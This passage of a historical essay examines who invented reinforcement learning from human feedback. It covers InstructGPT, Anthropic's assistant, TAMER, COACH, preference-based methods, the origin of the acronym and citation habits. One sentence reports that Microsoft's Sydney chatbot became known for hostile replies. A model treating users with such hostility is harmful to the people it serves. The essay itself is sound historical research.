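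The best-known result is that labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a carefully written introduction with examples to help it follow instructions, the figure fell to 71 percent. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the text, InstructGPT made up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

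Labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, which suggests that the result wasn't just due to labellers liking a model trained on their own choices. The result also held on prompts that people had written for GPT-3. However, the preferences came from a small group, mostly English-speaking contractors in the United States and Southeast Asia, who followed OpenAI's instructions and agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time.

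Reinforcement learning produced only part of the improvement. A model trained just on the written answers already did clearly better than GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had the helpful introduction, and reinforcement learning added a further gain. The comparison between small and large models therefore shows the value of the whole procedure, not what human comparisons and a reward model contribute by themselves.

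The two training stages for the largest InstructGPT model took 65 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is a day of calculation at a quadrillion operations a second. A company that already had a large model could make it much more useful with less than 2 percent of the computing used to build it, though it also had to pay labellers.

### Anthropic's assistant

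OpenAI published the InstructGPT paper in March 2022. A month later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described a similar system at Anthropic. According to *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, the labellers compared pairs of responses, picking the more helpful one for some prompts and the more harmless one for others. They wrote the second kind of prompt themselves to try to get harmful answers.

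InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when the result could be harmful, because Ouyang and colleagues had told labellers to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data. Anthropic trained one model on helpfulness comparisons alone and another on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. According to *Constitutional AI*, the second was significantly less harmful.

Bai and colleagues updated their reward models and policies about once a week with fresh feedback, a loop close to the one Akrour's group published in 2011. They also found that reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the starting model, so doubling the gain in reward required about four times the divergence.

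The Anthropic system is good evidence that the method worked outside OpenAI, but the two groups were not independent. Amanda Askell, for example, worked on InstructGPT before moving to Anthropic and is an author of both papers.

### Human feedback in translation and summarisation

Researchers in language processing had been moving towards the same method from a different starting point. They already used reinforcement learning to train translation and summarisation systems, usually with an automatic measure as the reward. For translation this was often BLEU, which compares a system's wording with a human translator's. They knew these measures were crude, so it was natural to use human judgments instead.

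Khanh Nguyen, Hal Daumé III and Jordan Boyd-Graber released *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* in July 2017, a month after the paper by Christiano and colleagues. According to Ziegler and colleagues, the reward was BLEU with several kinds of error added to imitate human raters. Like the work with simulated judges in 2011 and 2012, this tested whether a system could learn from imperfect feedback without testing it on feedback from people.

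In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Julia Kreutzer, Joshua Uyheng and Stefan Riezler learned a reward from people's judgements of translations and used it to train a translation system. Ziegler and colleagues, whose paper came out more than a year later, call this "off-policy reward learning", meaning that the judged translations came from a different policy than the one being trained.

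Florian Böhm, Yang Gao and colleagues took a very similar approach to summarisation in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019). They fitted a reward function to people's ratings of 2,500 summaries of news articles and trained a summariser to maximise it. People preferred its summaries to those of a system trained on ROUGE. Ziegler and colleagues describe this as concurrent work and say it examined the learned reward on news articles in more detail than they did. Stiennon and colleagues write that they follow both papers.

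Learning a reward from human judgements of text and then optimising it was therefore not new at OpenAI in 2019, or unique to it. Ziegler and colleagues differed mainly in using a large general-purpose language model for both the reward model and the policy, and in trying the method on several tasks with far more human data. Their work led to ChatGPT, which probably explains much of the difference in fame.

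### Why today's method could date from here

The best argument for this claim is a comparison of current practice with each earlier group's methods. Following the 2017 paper exactly would not produce a chatbot, because its policy started from random actions, with no written answers to imitate and nothing to keep it close to fluent text. Stiennon and colleagues had nearly everything needed, and InstructGPT added the range of tasks. In 2026, developers generally use human comparisons as one part of a longer training process that also includes feedback from AI models and rewards for answers a program can check.

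The language-model work also went beyond the 2017 experiments by having outsiders, rather than the researchers, teach goals that nobody knew how to write down. Ziegler and colleagues hired labellers to teach a model to write vividly, a quality no formula measures. Both their team and Stiennon's also tried training on automatic measures instead of human judgements, and people liked the results less. This is the clearest demonstration so far in this history that training on outsiders' judgements can work better than training on a reward that engineers know how to specify.

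The work was also difficult. The 2017 prototype gave disappointing results, and Christiano estimated that the work took about two and a half times as long as he had planned. The 2019 summariser learned the wrong behaviour from 60,000 human choices. Much of the progress in 2020 came from managing labellers better. The 2017 experiments had hardly needed this unglamorous work because they used short descriptions and games that were easy to judge.

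### The objection that the parts already existed

Almost every part of InstructGPT has an earlier source. The reward model came from the 2017 paper and, through it, from preference-based reinforcement learning. The KL penalty came from Jaques and colleagues. All three OpenAI papers used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017, and the pre-trained models were GPT-2 and GPT-3. Stiennon and colleagues credit their method of fitting the reward model to research on ranking search results, some of which used data on users' clicks. Even the application to text had precedents in work by Kreutzer and Böhm.

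The people who did the work described it in much the same way. Ziegler and colleagues say they got their results by "straightforwardly applying reward learning to language generation", and Ouyang and colleagues call InstructGPT "a direct application of RLHF". It would be odd to credit them with inventing a method they say they applied. Three of the eight people who wrote the 2019 paper, Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown, had also worked on the 2017 paper, so they had little reason to exaggerate how new the later work was.

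Combining existing parts can still be an invention if the combination does something the parts could not. Pairing a pre-trained model with a KL penalty probably qualifies, because it let a few thousand human choices steer a system with an enormous number of possible outputs. But Jaques and colleagues had published that pairing in 2016, using rules of music theory instead of human judgments. That leaves OpenAI with credit for adding human comparisons, making the method work on large language models, and extending it to almost any request a user might type.

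The language-model work that led to InstructGPT has a strong claim to credit for the first useful product and the standard recipe, but a weak claim to the idea. RLHF began in 2019 or later only if it is defined as a method for language models. That would exclude the 2017 paper, which the people who built InstructGPT cite as the origin of their technique.

### Whether others would soon have done the same

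*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* mainly defends this work against the charge that it sped up dangerous AI development. The debate under it is relevant to the question of credit because both sides had to estimate what would have happened without OpenAI's team.

Christiano thought RLHF would have come anyway. He said that John Schulman's team had probably built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, who specialised in reinforcement learning, would have turned to language models regardless. He also thought ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had just trained it to imitate good conversations. In his view, people noticed it because it was easy to use and because they hadn't realised how good language models had become.

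A commenter disagreed on both points. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that getting the same behaviour from written examples would have been much harder. He added that Schulman was a poor example of an independent inventor, because Schulman shared Christiano's interest in safety and worked at the same company.

The most useful evidence in the discussion comes from comparing two OpenAI models from 2022. According to a reply to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, OpenAI seems to have trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the model outputs that human reviewers had rated highest. For text-davinci-003, it used reinforcement learning with a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference between them. Another commenter, who had tested text-davinci-002 in conversation, found ChatGPT clearly better on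 its release day. But ChatGPT also differed in other ways, and other commenters noted that even the two davinci models might have been trained on different data.

Text-davinci-002 is a poor guide to what would have happened without RLHF, because it still learned from people's ratings of its outputs, though without a reward model to extend those ratings to new outputs. According to the same reply, some people already used "RLHF" broadly enough to include this. If simpler methods of learning from human judgements would have done nearly as well, that weakens the case for the exact recipe of 2019 to 2022, but it also suggests that somebody would have found a method that worked.

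Some commenters treated Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft added to Bing in early 2023, as a natural experiment. Sydney soon became known for hostile replies, and one commenter argued that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and that the result was not a viable product. This is weak evidence, because the commenter was guessing about how Sydney was trained, and another commenter blamed poor training data.

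Kreutzer and colleagues had learned a reward from human judgements of translations by 2018, and in 2019 the groups of Böhm and Jaques were both training language systems on human feedback without OpenAI's involvement. Pre-trained models were improving quickly and their outputs obviously needed correction, so somebody would very likely have trained them on human feedback within a few years even without OpenAI. It is much less certain that they would have hired dozens of labellers and released the result to the public by 2022.

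One commenter concluded that if others would have done the work anyway, Christiano's part in it made no difference. Christiano replied that doing something sooner and in a different way matters, and that this is the main effect of most work in science and engineering.

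## Which features define the method, and who had each first

Researchers have never agreed on what counts as RLHF. The definitions in use differ mainly in which features they require, and each of the four claims to credit holds under at least one of them.

| System | Learned model of human judgement | Comparisons | Optimises long-run reward | Deep networks | Tests with real people | Pre-trained language model with KL penalty |
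|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobot (2000–2001) | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| TAMER (2008) | Yes | No | No (added in 2013) | No (added in 2017) | Yes | No |
| COACH (2017) | No | No | Yes, if the trainer looks ahead | No (added in 2019) | Yes | No |
| Akrour and colleagues (2012) | Yes, but of a scripted judge | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Wilson and colleagues (2012) | Partly: a guess at the policy a synthetic expert has in mind | Yes | No | No | No | No |
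| The 2017 paper | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ziegler and colleagues (2019) | Yes | Yes | Only within one response | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| InstructGPT (2022) | Yes | Yes | Only within one response | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Among these systems, Cobot was the first to learn from real people and the first to maximise their rewards over time. TAMER was the first to learn a model of a person's judgement, which Knox and Stone saw as setting it apart from earlier methods. The 2011 papers by Akrour's and Cheng's groups were the first to use comparisons, and the 2017 paper was the first to use deep networks. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues wrote that learning models of human judgement had a long history but that researchers had only recently applied it to modern deep learning. Their paper was the first to combine human choices with a pre-trained language model and a KL penalty.

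The 2017 system has five of the six features, and no earlier system in the table has more than three. The count is a little unfair to the earlier work, because these are the features that later systems kept. People who teach robots in person might have chosen live teaching and learning within minutes instead. The 2017 Atari agents, which needed hundreds of hours of play, would have done badly on both.

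Cobot used its users' rewards directly. *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018), a paper on teaching agents with spoken instructions, cites Cobot as its example of this early practice.

TAMER relies on the trainer's feedback to account for an action's later effects. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) trained agents to cross a 10-by-10 grid using several kinds of feedback. When the feedback was the ordinary reward for each step, TAMER did poorly, while a version of COACH and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to maximise the reward. That reward doesn't account for later effects, so an agent that considers only the next piece of feedback can't use it to plan.

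The entries for deep networks show that older methods could add them later. According to *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), Deep TAMER agents came to play better than the people who had trained them. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, added a deep network to COACH. Their agents learned tasks in the game Minecraft from raw pixels, with 10 to 15 minutes of live feedback. But they had to make several changes to COACH that they call critical, such as training part of the network on images before any person gave feedback. Adding a deep network therefore took real work for the human-reward researchers too, which supports the 2017 team's claim that scaling up was hard.

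### The earliest work under each definition

Broadly defined, RLHF is any reinforcement learning in which people's feedback determines what the agent tries to achieve. The earliest such system in the table is Cobot, which began learning from LambdaMOO users in 2000. None of the four claims is for Cobot, so most people who argue about the origin of RLHF probably define it as more than collecting rewards from people.

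A middle definition requires the agent to learn a model of someone's judgements and to maximise the modelled score over a whole course of behaviour. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag met it in 2011, a year before the paper in the table, but their judge was a program. If the judgements have to come from real people, Knox and Stone were first, with VI-TAMER in 2013. If those people also have to give comparisons instead of ratings, the first work dates from 2017.

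Under a narrow definition that also requires deep networks, the 2017 paper is again first. If the definition also requires a pre-trained language model and a KL penalty, the credit goes to Ziegler and colleagues for their 2019 work.

One way to test a definition of RLHF is to check whether it covers the systems that nearly everyone calls RLHF. Several popular requirements fail this test. Requiring a language model excludes the 2017 paper. Requiring the agent to plan over many actions makes InstructGPT a doubtful case, because its developers treated a whole response as one action. Requiring a reward model excludes newer methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, which Kaufmann and colleagues describe as RLHF without reward learning. The definitions that best fit current usage are therefore rather loose, and they tend to include work from before 2017, which makes it hard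 to date RLHF to that year by definition alone.

### How the main survey draws the line

The survey by Kaufmann and colleagues uses one of these loose definitions, which requires only that human feedback define the agent's objective. In their scheme, preference-based reinforcement learning covers relative feedback, such as comparisons of trajectories or actions. RLHF also covers numerical ratings, good-or-bad criticism, corrections, advice about actions, natural language, and unintentional signals.

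They present this scheme as their own reading of how people use the terms, and they admit that usage is inconsistent. Some researchers restrict the older term to methods that learn a policy directly from preferences, while others, including Christiano and colleagues, also use it for methods that learn a reward.

Both TAMER and COACH meet the definition, because in each the trainer's ratings are the agent's only objective. Kaufmann and colleagues name the two in their survey as notable examples of learning directly from human reward. The only possible reason to exclude TAMER is Knox and Stone's remark that it is not a reinforcement learning algorithm in the textbook sense, but the survey treats this whole line of research as part of reinforcement learning.

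The survey then mostly leaves out TAMER and COACH, because its scope is much narrower than its definition. It concentrates on methods that learn a reward model interactively and derive the objective from it alone. The agent must also keep learning without waiting for a person, and the person must not have to be there all the time. COACH has no reward model. TAMER has one, but its trainer normally sits and watches the agent.

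Kaufmann and colleagues write that this last condition "distinguishes RLHF from more direct methods" of involving a person. Taken literally, this sentence gives the survey a second, stricter definition of RLHF. That definition fits the 2017 paper very well, since its agents kept training while people compared clips. It fits the 2011 work less well, because the robot practised alone between demonstrations but then had to stop for the expert's verdict. The sentence is probably better read as explaining the survey's scope than as defining RLHF.

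The survey's date of 2011 for the origin of modern RLHF also deserves some caution, because the survey partly credits one of its own authors. Eyke Hüllermeier co-wrote both the survey and the work on preference-based reinforcement learning by Cheng's group in Germany. The technical case for Akrour's group, which did not include Hüllermeier, is strong enough without the survey's support, but the case for ranking Cheng's group alongside it is much weaker.

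### Human feedback on top of a reward

*Perspectives on the Social Impacts of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023) gives another definition, in which an RLHF agent learns from a human teacher "in addition to the reward signal". Read strictly, this excludes the 2017 paper, because the researchers hid each game's reward from the agent. It also excludes InstructGPT, which had no other reward for following instructions. The wording is probably careless, but it exactly describes an older line of research.

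That line includes the simulated robot of Thomaz and Breazeal, which learned from a person's reward and the task's reward together. It also includes a paper with almost the modern name, by Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*. They let a person train the car with TAMER while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned from the task's own reward, which was −1 for every step before the car reached the top of the hill. They tried two ways of using Ĥ, the learned model of the trainer's reward. One was to add it to the task's reward:

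new reward = task reward + w × Ĥ(s, a)

where w sets how much influence the trainer has. The other was to leave the reward alone and use Ĥ only when choosing an action. The agent then takes the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + w × Ĥ(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is its estimate of the long-run task reward.

Suppose the agent estimates that it will need 50 more steps if it accelerates left and 49 if it accelerates right, so Q is −50 for left and −49 for right. Based on Q alone, it would accelerate right. If the model predicts a human reward of 0.5 for left and −0.2 for right, and w is 10, adding w times the predicted reward to Q gives −45 for left and −51 for right, so the agent accelerates left.

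Two of the researchers did the training, in bursts of ten episodes. Using Ĥ only to choose actions made the agent significantly better than the standard algorithm alone. Adding Ĥ to the reward helped at first, but performance collapsed within 50 episodes after the trainer left and took about 100 more to recover. Knox and colleagues linked the collapse to the way the algorithm carries predicted rewards back from later steps to earlier ones. Knox and Stone's later work on "positive circuits" found a related problem with adding up human reward over time.

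Knox and colleagues say these agents were the first to learn a model of human reward while using it to guide reinforcement learning. This was six years before the 2017 paper. But the task's own reward still defined good behaviour, and the person's feedback only helped the agent learn it sooner. Under Kaufmann and colleagues' definition, this isn't RLHF, because the human feedback doesn't define the objective.

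### Where the name came from

Knox and Stone varied their terms. They used "human feedback" again in *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (July 2011). The next year they preferred "reward", as in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, where "MDP reward" means the reward programmed into the task. Knox's 2012 doctoral thesis is titled *Learning from human-generated reward*. Others in this line of research use "learning from feedback", including Poole and Lee (2021) in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, a review of work that uses brain signals as the feedback.

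Researchers who worked with comparisons used the term "preference-based reinforcement learning", and Lambert notes that the early literature also used "reinforcement learning from human preferences". The title of the 2017 paper, "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", has "preferences" where the later name has "feedback".

The earliest known use of the exact phrase "reinforcement learning from human feedback" is in a February 2019 paper by Arumugam and colleagues, who apply it to TAMER, an alternative to COACH. They also call Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method "TAMER-inspired". Christiano's group doesn't say this and credits Akrour's group as the source of its basic approach. The 2017 method does resemble TAMER, but Arumugam and colleagues were extending COACH and would naturally have related the method to those they knew. Their remark is therefore weak evidence that Christiano's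 group got the idea from TAMER.

OpenAI had no fixed name for the method at first. In *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, its post on the 2020 summarisation work, the closest phrase to "reinforcement learning from human feedback" is "RL fine-tuning with human feedback".

The earliest known use of the acronym is in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, published in December 2021 by Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic. They were studying reward models, which they call preference models, and mention that these can be used for "reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)", citing the 2017 paper. Amodei and Tom Brown co-wrote both papers. Askell and colleagues use the acronym in passing and don't present it as new, so they may well have been using it in conversation for some time.

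The acronym spread quickly among researchers in 2022, months before ChatGPT made it famous. The InstructGPT paper used it, and a blog post from soon after the models' release is titled *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*. In April, Bai and colleagues put the full phrase in their title and the acronym in their abstract.

The date of the acronym is fairly firm. Kaufmann and colleagues also cite Askell's paper first when they describe how researchers coined the term, although an earlier use could still turn up in a talk or blog post. The date of the full phrase is much less certain, because anyone in the field might have put those ordinary words together, and an earlier example could easily appear in the body of a paper with a different title.

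Kaufmann and colleagues write in their survey that RLHF at first meant learning from relative feedback, such as comparisons. This is true of the acronym, but Arumugam and colleagues had already used the phrase for TAMER, which learns from ratings. Supporters of TAMER can therefore cite the first known use of the phrase, and supporters of the 2017 paper can cite the first known use of the acronym. Neither is much of an argument, because in both cases the name came later than the method.

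### The case that nobody invented it

In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) describe RLHF as "the intellectual culmination of several distinct domains". They begin with the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised readers to weigh how good or bad an outcome would be together with how likely it was. Jeremy Bentham later argued that everything in life could be weighed this way, and they credit Frank Ramsey with the first quantitative use of these ideas, in 1931.

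The economic theory closest to a reward model is from the 1940s. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, each outcome can be given a number such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. The proof also suggests how to find the numbers.

Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C, and we score A as 1 and C as 0. We then offer them either B for certain or a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. If they find the two equally good when p is 0.7, B's score is 0.7. The person never has to give a number for how good B is, which is also why comparisons are attractive in RLHF.

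Real people are less consistent than this, and psychologists developed formulas for choices that vary. In 1927, L. L. Thurstone proposed that the impression an item makes varies from one occasion to the next, and that people choose whichever item makes the stronger impression at the time. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the probability of choosing A over B is Φ((a − b) / σ), where a and b are the average impressions and σ measures how much the difference between the two impressions varies. Wilson and colleagues used a formula of the same form in 2012. Bradley and Terry's 1952 formula also gives the probability of choosing one item over another, but uses a slightly different curve. In 1959, R. Duncan Luce generalised it to any number of options by giving each a weight and dividing that weight by the total to get the probability of choosing the option. Ziegler and colleagues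 used Luce's rule, with exp(score) as the weight, to calculate the probability that a labeller would pick each of four responses.

The part of RLHF that chooses actions comes from optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system towards a goal. Lambert and colleagues trace it to Richard Bellman's work of 1957. Bellman's equation defines the value of a situation s by looking one step ahead:

V(s) = the highest value, over all actions a, of R(s, a) + γ × V(s′)

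where R(s, a) is the immediate reward and s′ is the situation that follows. Solving it gives the best long-run plan without listing every possible sequence of actions. VI-TAMER applied this equation repeatedly, with the model of the trainer's reward in place of R. The word "reinforcement" came from the psychology of animal learning, and engineers were writing about "reinforcement learning" by the 1960s.

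So by 1960 researchers had published an argument that numbers can represent preferences, a formula for estimating those numbers from people's choices, and an equation for choosing actions to maximise a number over time. The strongest case that RLHF had no single inventor is that all four groups of candidates worked with parts that were decades old, and later groups could go further largely because they had faster computers and better neural networks. Lambert takes a similar view in his textbook, where he describes modern deep learning as one of three areas that came together in RLHF.

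### Whether old tools give priority

None of this older work contains the idea of a machine learning what to do from people's judgements. Bellman's equation takes the reward as given. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory describes the choices of a consistent person and has no learning agent. Bradley and Terry's method scores only items that people have compared. Turning it into a reward model meant replacing the list of scores with a function of the behaviour's features, as Akrour's group did for robots.

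These tools are also used too widely to show who invented RLHF. Chess ratings rest on much the same formula as the usual reward model, and a great deal of reinforcement learning, including nearly every agent that has learned a video game, depends on Bellman's equation. Crediting Bellman with RLHF for supplying the equation would mean crediting him with those agents too.

An earlier idea can resemble RLHF without having influenced it. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, is much closer to reward modelling than anything in the *Port-Royal Logic*. Yet Lambert and colleagues find little mention of it in the RLHF literature, which they attribute to the engineering path by which RLHF developed. Bradley and Terry have a stronger claim to be ancestors of RLHF, because Christiano and colleagues used their formula. It would be hard to show that anyone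 needed the *Port-Royal Logic* to build an RLHF system.

Lambert and colleagues mainly want to identify assumptions that RLHF inherited from older fields and that may not hold for language models, rather than to argue about priority. Reinforcement learning usually assumes a fixed reward, for example, but people's preferences drift. A reward model also merges many people's choices into one score, although Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1950 shows that no method of combining people's rankings can satisfy every one of a short list of fairness conditions. If the older theories fit together this badly, combining them took more than putting existing parts together, and the people who made the combination work deserve credit for it. For early work on RLHF itself, Lambert and colleagues cite the 2017 paper and the survey of preference-based methods by Wirth and colleagues from the same year.

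The recent history better supports the view that RLHF had no single inventor. Between 2000 and 2019, at least five groups were each first to contribute a feature in the table. Some of these groups overlapped. Stone co-wrote papers on both Cobot and TAMER, and Christiano worked on both the 2017 paper and its first application to language models. But no one person worked on all of it, and the researchers who introduced comparisons in 2011 had no part in either TAMER or the OpenAI work.

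## Whom later research papers and textbooks credit

In the 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues said they had modeled their work on that of Akrour's and Wilson's groups. But many people who work on RLHF today probably learned about it from later papers, most of which say much less about where it came from. Six papers published between 2018 and 2022 span RLHF's development from Atari games to chatbots, and the later ones do not cite the earlier researchers.

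Two of the six date from November 2018. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, combined the 2017 method with demonstrations by an expert player and tested it on nine games. Leike, Krueger and colleagues, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, set out a research plan for learning a reward function from a user's feedback and training an agent to maximise it. The other four are the language-model papers by Ziegler, Stiennon, Ouyang and Bai, each with colleagues.

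In the table, "yes" means that the authors cite at least one paper by that person or group.

| Paper | Knox and Stone (TAMER) | MacGlashan (COACH) | Akrour | Wilson | Fürnkranz | The 2017 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibarz and colleagues, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leike and colleagues, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in its list of feedback types | Yes | Yes |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
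| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | No | No | No | No | No | No |

The papers stop crediting the older work between November 2018 and September 2019, when OpenAI's researchers turned from games to language. Later papers credit none of the five groups, and by April 2022 they no longer credit the 2017 paper either.

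### How the 2018 papers describe the older work

Ibarz and colleagues describe "a large body of work" on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings and list nine examples, including papers by Knox and Stone, Akrour, Wilson and Fürnkranz. They call the 2017 paper the "direct predecessor" of their own, which doesn't settle who originated the method.

Ibarz and colleagues also cite COACH elsewhere in the paper, when explaining a failure. In games that need a lot of exploration, the human judge tried to help by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This created what they call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and useless behaviour. They say that the effect is not new and cite MacGlashan and colleagues to show that people are bad at shaping rewards. The rewarding loops that Knox and Stone called "positive circuits" in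 2012 are a closer match, but the only Knox and Stone paper in the reference list is from 2009. A "yes" in the table can therefore mean anything from crediting a predecessor to borrowing one observation.

Leike and colleagues sort earlier research by the kind of feedback people gave. They put Fürnkranz's and Akrour's work under preferences over trajectories, COACH under advantage, and TAMER under value (expected long-run reward). Ibarz and colleagues instead class TAMER as "policy feedback" and say that Deep TAMER trains the policy directly from feedback, without learning a reward function. Jan Leike and Shane Legg co-wrote both papers, so even researchers who worked together had not settled on how to classify TAMER.

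Neither label identifies TAMER as an early reward model, although Knox and Stone described Ĥ as a model of the trainer's reward. "Value" reasonably describes the 2008 version, which relied on the trainer to consider the future effects of the agent's actions, but not VI-TAMER, which did its own planning.

The label affects credit because Leike and colleagues then contrast value feedback with reward modelling. They argue that giving feedback on value or advantage requires knowing roughly how to do the task well, while training a reward model only requires judging outcomes. They therefore treat TAMER as an alternative to reward modelling, whereas a supporter of TAMER would call it the first example of it. For reward modelling from trajectory preferences with deep networks, they cite the 2017 paper and the translation work of Kreutzer and colleagues.

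### What replaced the older work

Ten months later, Ziegler and colleagues mentioned "a long history of work" on learning models of reward from people, but gave no names or references. In the same sentence, they cited only papers from 2017 and 2018, for the application to deep learning.

They must have known about the earlier researchers. Dario Amodei and Geoffrey Irving co-wrote both this paper and the one by Ibarz and colleagues, which cites all five groups. Christiano had credited Akrour and Wilson in 2017. This paper's acknowledgements also thank Leike for comments.

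Ziegler and colleagues instead discuss reinforcement learning for language. They cite systems for translation, summarisation, dialogue and story writing, most of which used automatic rewards. This suited readers who worked on language and would have wanted to know how the method differed from training on BLEU or ROUGE. But in a passage on choosing which examples to send to labellers, they also cite older research from outside language, dating as far back as 2008. They don't mention APRIL or the work of Wilson and colleagues, who had studied how to choose questions for a person training an agent.

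Stiennon and colleagues traced their reward model to research on ranking search results, citing papers from as early as 1989. They did not include TAMER or preference-based reinforcement learning in this history. Although Christiano led their team, they mentioned his 2017 paper only in a citation shared with Ibarz's, as part of "a related line of research" on simulated environments.

Tracing the method back to search engines is technically fair, because a program that learns from people's choices to put good results above bad ones does much the same job as a reward model. But this ancestry doesn't account for the second half of the method, in which an agent changes its behaviour to earn a higher score.

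Stiennon and colleagues cite a more surprising source for their decision to collect comparisons instead of ratings. In a footnote, they say that recent work supports this choice, and give as an example a 2019 paper on evaluating chatbots. Preference-based reinforcement learning began with the argument for comparisons in 2011, but someone who read only this footnote would think the argument was about a year old. Still, the chatbot paper may well have been more useful for deciding how to question people about text than the early experiments with simulated judges.

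Ouyang and colleagues make the strongest historical claim of the six groups. They write that RLHF was "originally developed for training simple robots in simulated environments and Atari games", citing the 2017 paper and Ibarz's. This is correct if "RLHF" means the combination of comparisons, a neural reward model and deep reinforcement learning, but wrong under any broader definition. Ibarz's paper itself contains the list of nine earlier examples.

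They also say that similar work with human feedback in other areas of language influenced the summarisation research. They cite nine papers on dialogue, translation, semantic parsing (turning sentences into a formal representation of their meaning), story generation, review generation and evidence extraction. Stiennon and colleagues had listed the same nine papers two years earlier, under the same six topics and in the same order. Four people worked on both papers, and researchers often reuse their own summaries of a field.

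One of the nine, a 2016 translation paper, is probably listed by mistake. Stiennon and colleagues cite it as an example of both human feedback and training on BLEU, and Ouyang and colleagues kept it in the human-feedback list. Mistakes and omissions can pass from one paper to the next this way.

Bai and colleagues treat "reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)" as a known technique and give no source for it in their introduction. They compare their system mainly with InstructGPT and with LaMDA, a Google chatbot, both from 2022. Their reference list includes nothing from before 2014, so it leaves out TAMER and the preference-based work of 2011 and 2012. COACH was published in 2017, within the period the list covers.

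### Was the 2017 method "TAMER-inspired"?

In their 2019 paper on Deep COACH, Arumugam and colleagues called the 2017 method "TAMER-inspired", whereas the 2017 team had credited Akrour.

The 2017 team is the better source on where the idea came from, because its members knew what they had read. Their statement describes a resemblance, though, and doesn't establish that they learned the approach from Akrour's papers. Arumugam and colleagues use the phrase once, in passing, and don't offer evidence of influence either, such as a conversation or an acknowledgement.

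Arumugam and colleagues describe the 2017 method as turning people's preferences into numerical rewards and then training a regression model to predict them, which is close to how TAMER works. But in the 2017 method, people don't assign numbers to clips.

Suppose a person prefers clip A to clip B. TAMER would need a target for each clip, perhaps +1 for A and −1 for B, and would adjust its predictions towards those targets. The 2017 reward model learns only from the choice. Only the gap between the two clips' scores matters, so scores of 5 and 3 fit the choice exactly as well as 1 and −1. The summary therefore makes the two methods look more alike than they are.

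The two methods are still similar, because both fit a model to judgements from real people. But Akrour's work is the closer match, since it already used comparisons and scores for a whole course of behaviour. The 2017 paper's credit is therefore more accurate than the Deep COACH paper's remark.

Arumugam and colleagues grouped TAMER with the 2017 method because they wanted to contrast COACH with methods that first learn a model of reward. They also pointed out that the 2017 agents needed millions of steps to learn.

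Michael Littman co-wrote both this paper and the original COACH paper, so the remark is a rare comment on credit from one of the earlier researchers. It isn't self-serving, because TAMER was a competing method that this paper criticises.

The Deep COACH paper by Arumugam and colleagues discusses TAMER, Deep TAMER and several other ways of teaching agents by human reward, but its related-work section doesn't mention Akrour, Wilson or Fürnkranz. If they thought of comparisons as a recent addition to TAMER, that would explain the phrase "TAMER-inspired" quite well. Like OpenAI's language researchers, they wrote history from the part of the field they knew best.

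### The order of events in Lambert's textbook

Nathan Lambert's textbook on RLHF credits the human-reward researchers, whom most of the language-model papers leave out. His history goes from TAMER to COACH and then to the 2017 paper, which he calls the primary reference.

This order is reasonable, but Lambert places COACH at the same time as TAMER or soon after it, when it came out more than eight years later. The error is small and doesn't affect his explanation of either method, but it makes research on human reward look like a brief effort around 2008 that ended long before OpenAI and DeepMind took up the problem. With the correct date, COACH and the 2017 paper are competing answers to the same question.

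"Primary reference" could mean the paper that started the method or the one people should cite for it. Lambert probably means something close to the first, since he also describes the 2017 paper as "introducing RLHF". He mentions TAMER just before, so his readers can at least see that the 2017 team built on earlier work, while the InstructGPT paper gives its readers no sign of this.

### Neglect or ordinary habit

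The pattern in the citation table has several innocent explanations, some more convincing than others, though it could also be read as a rich laboratory writing academics out of history.

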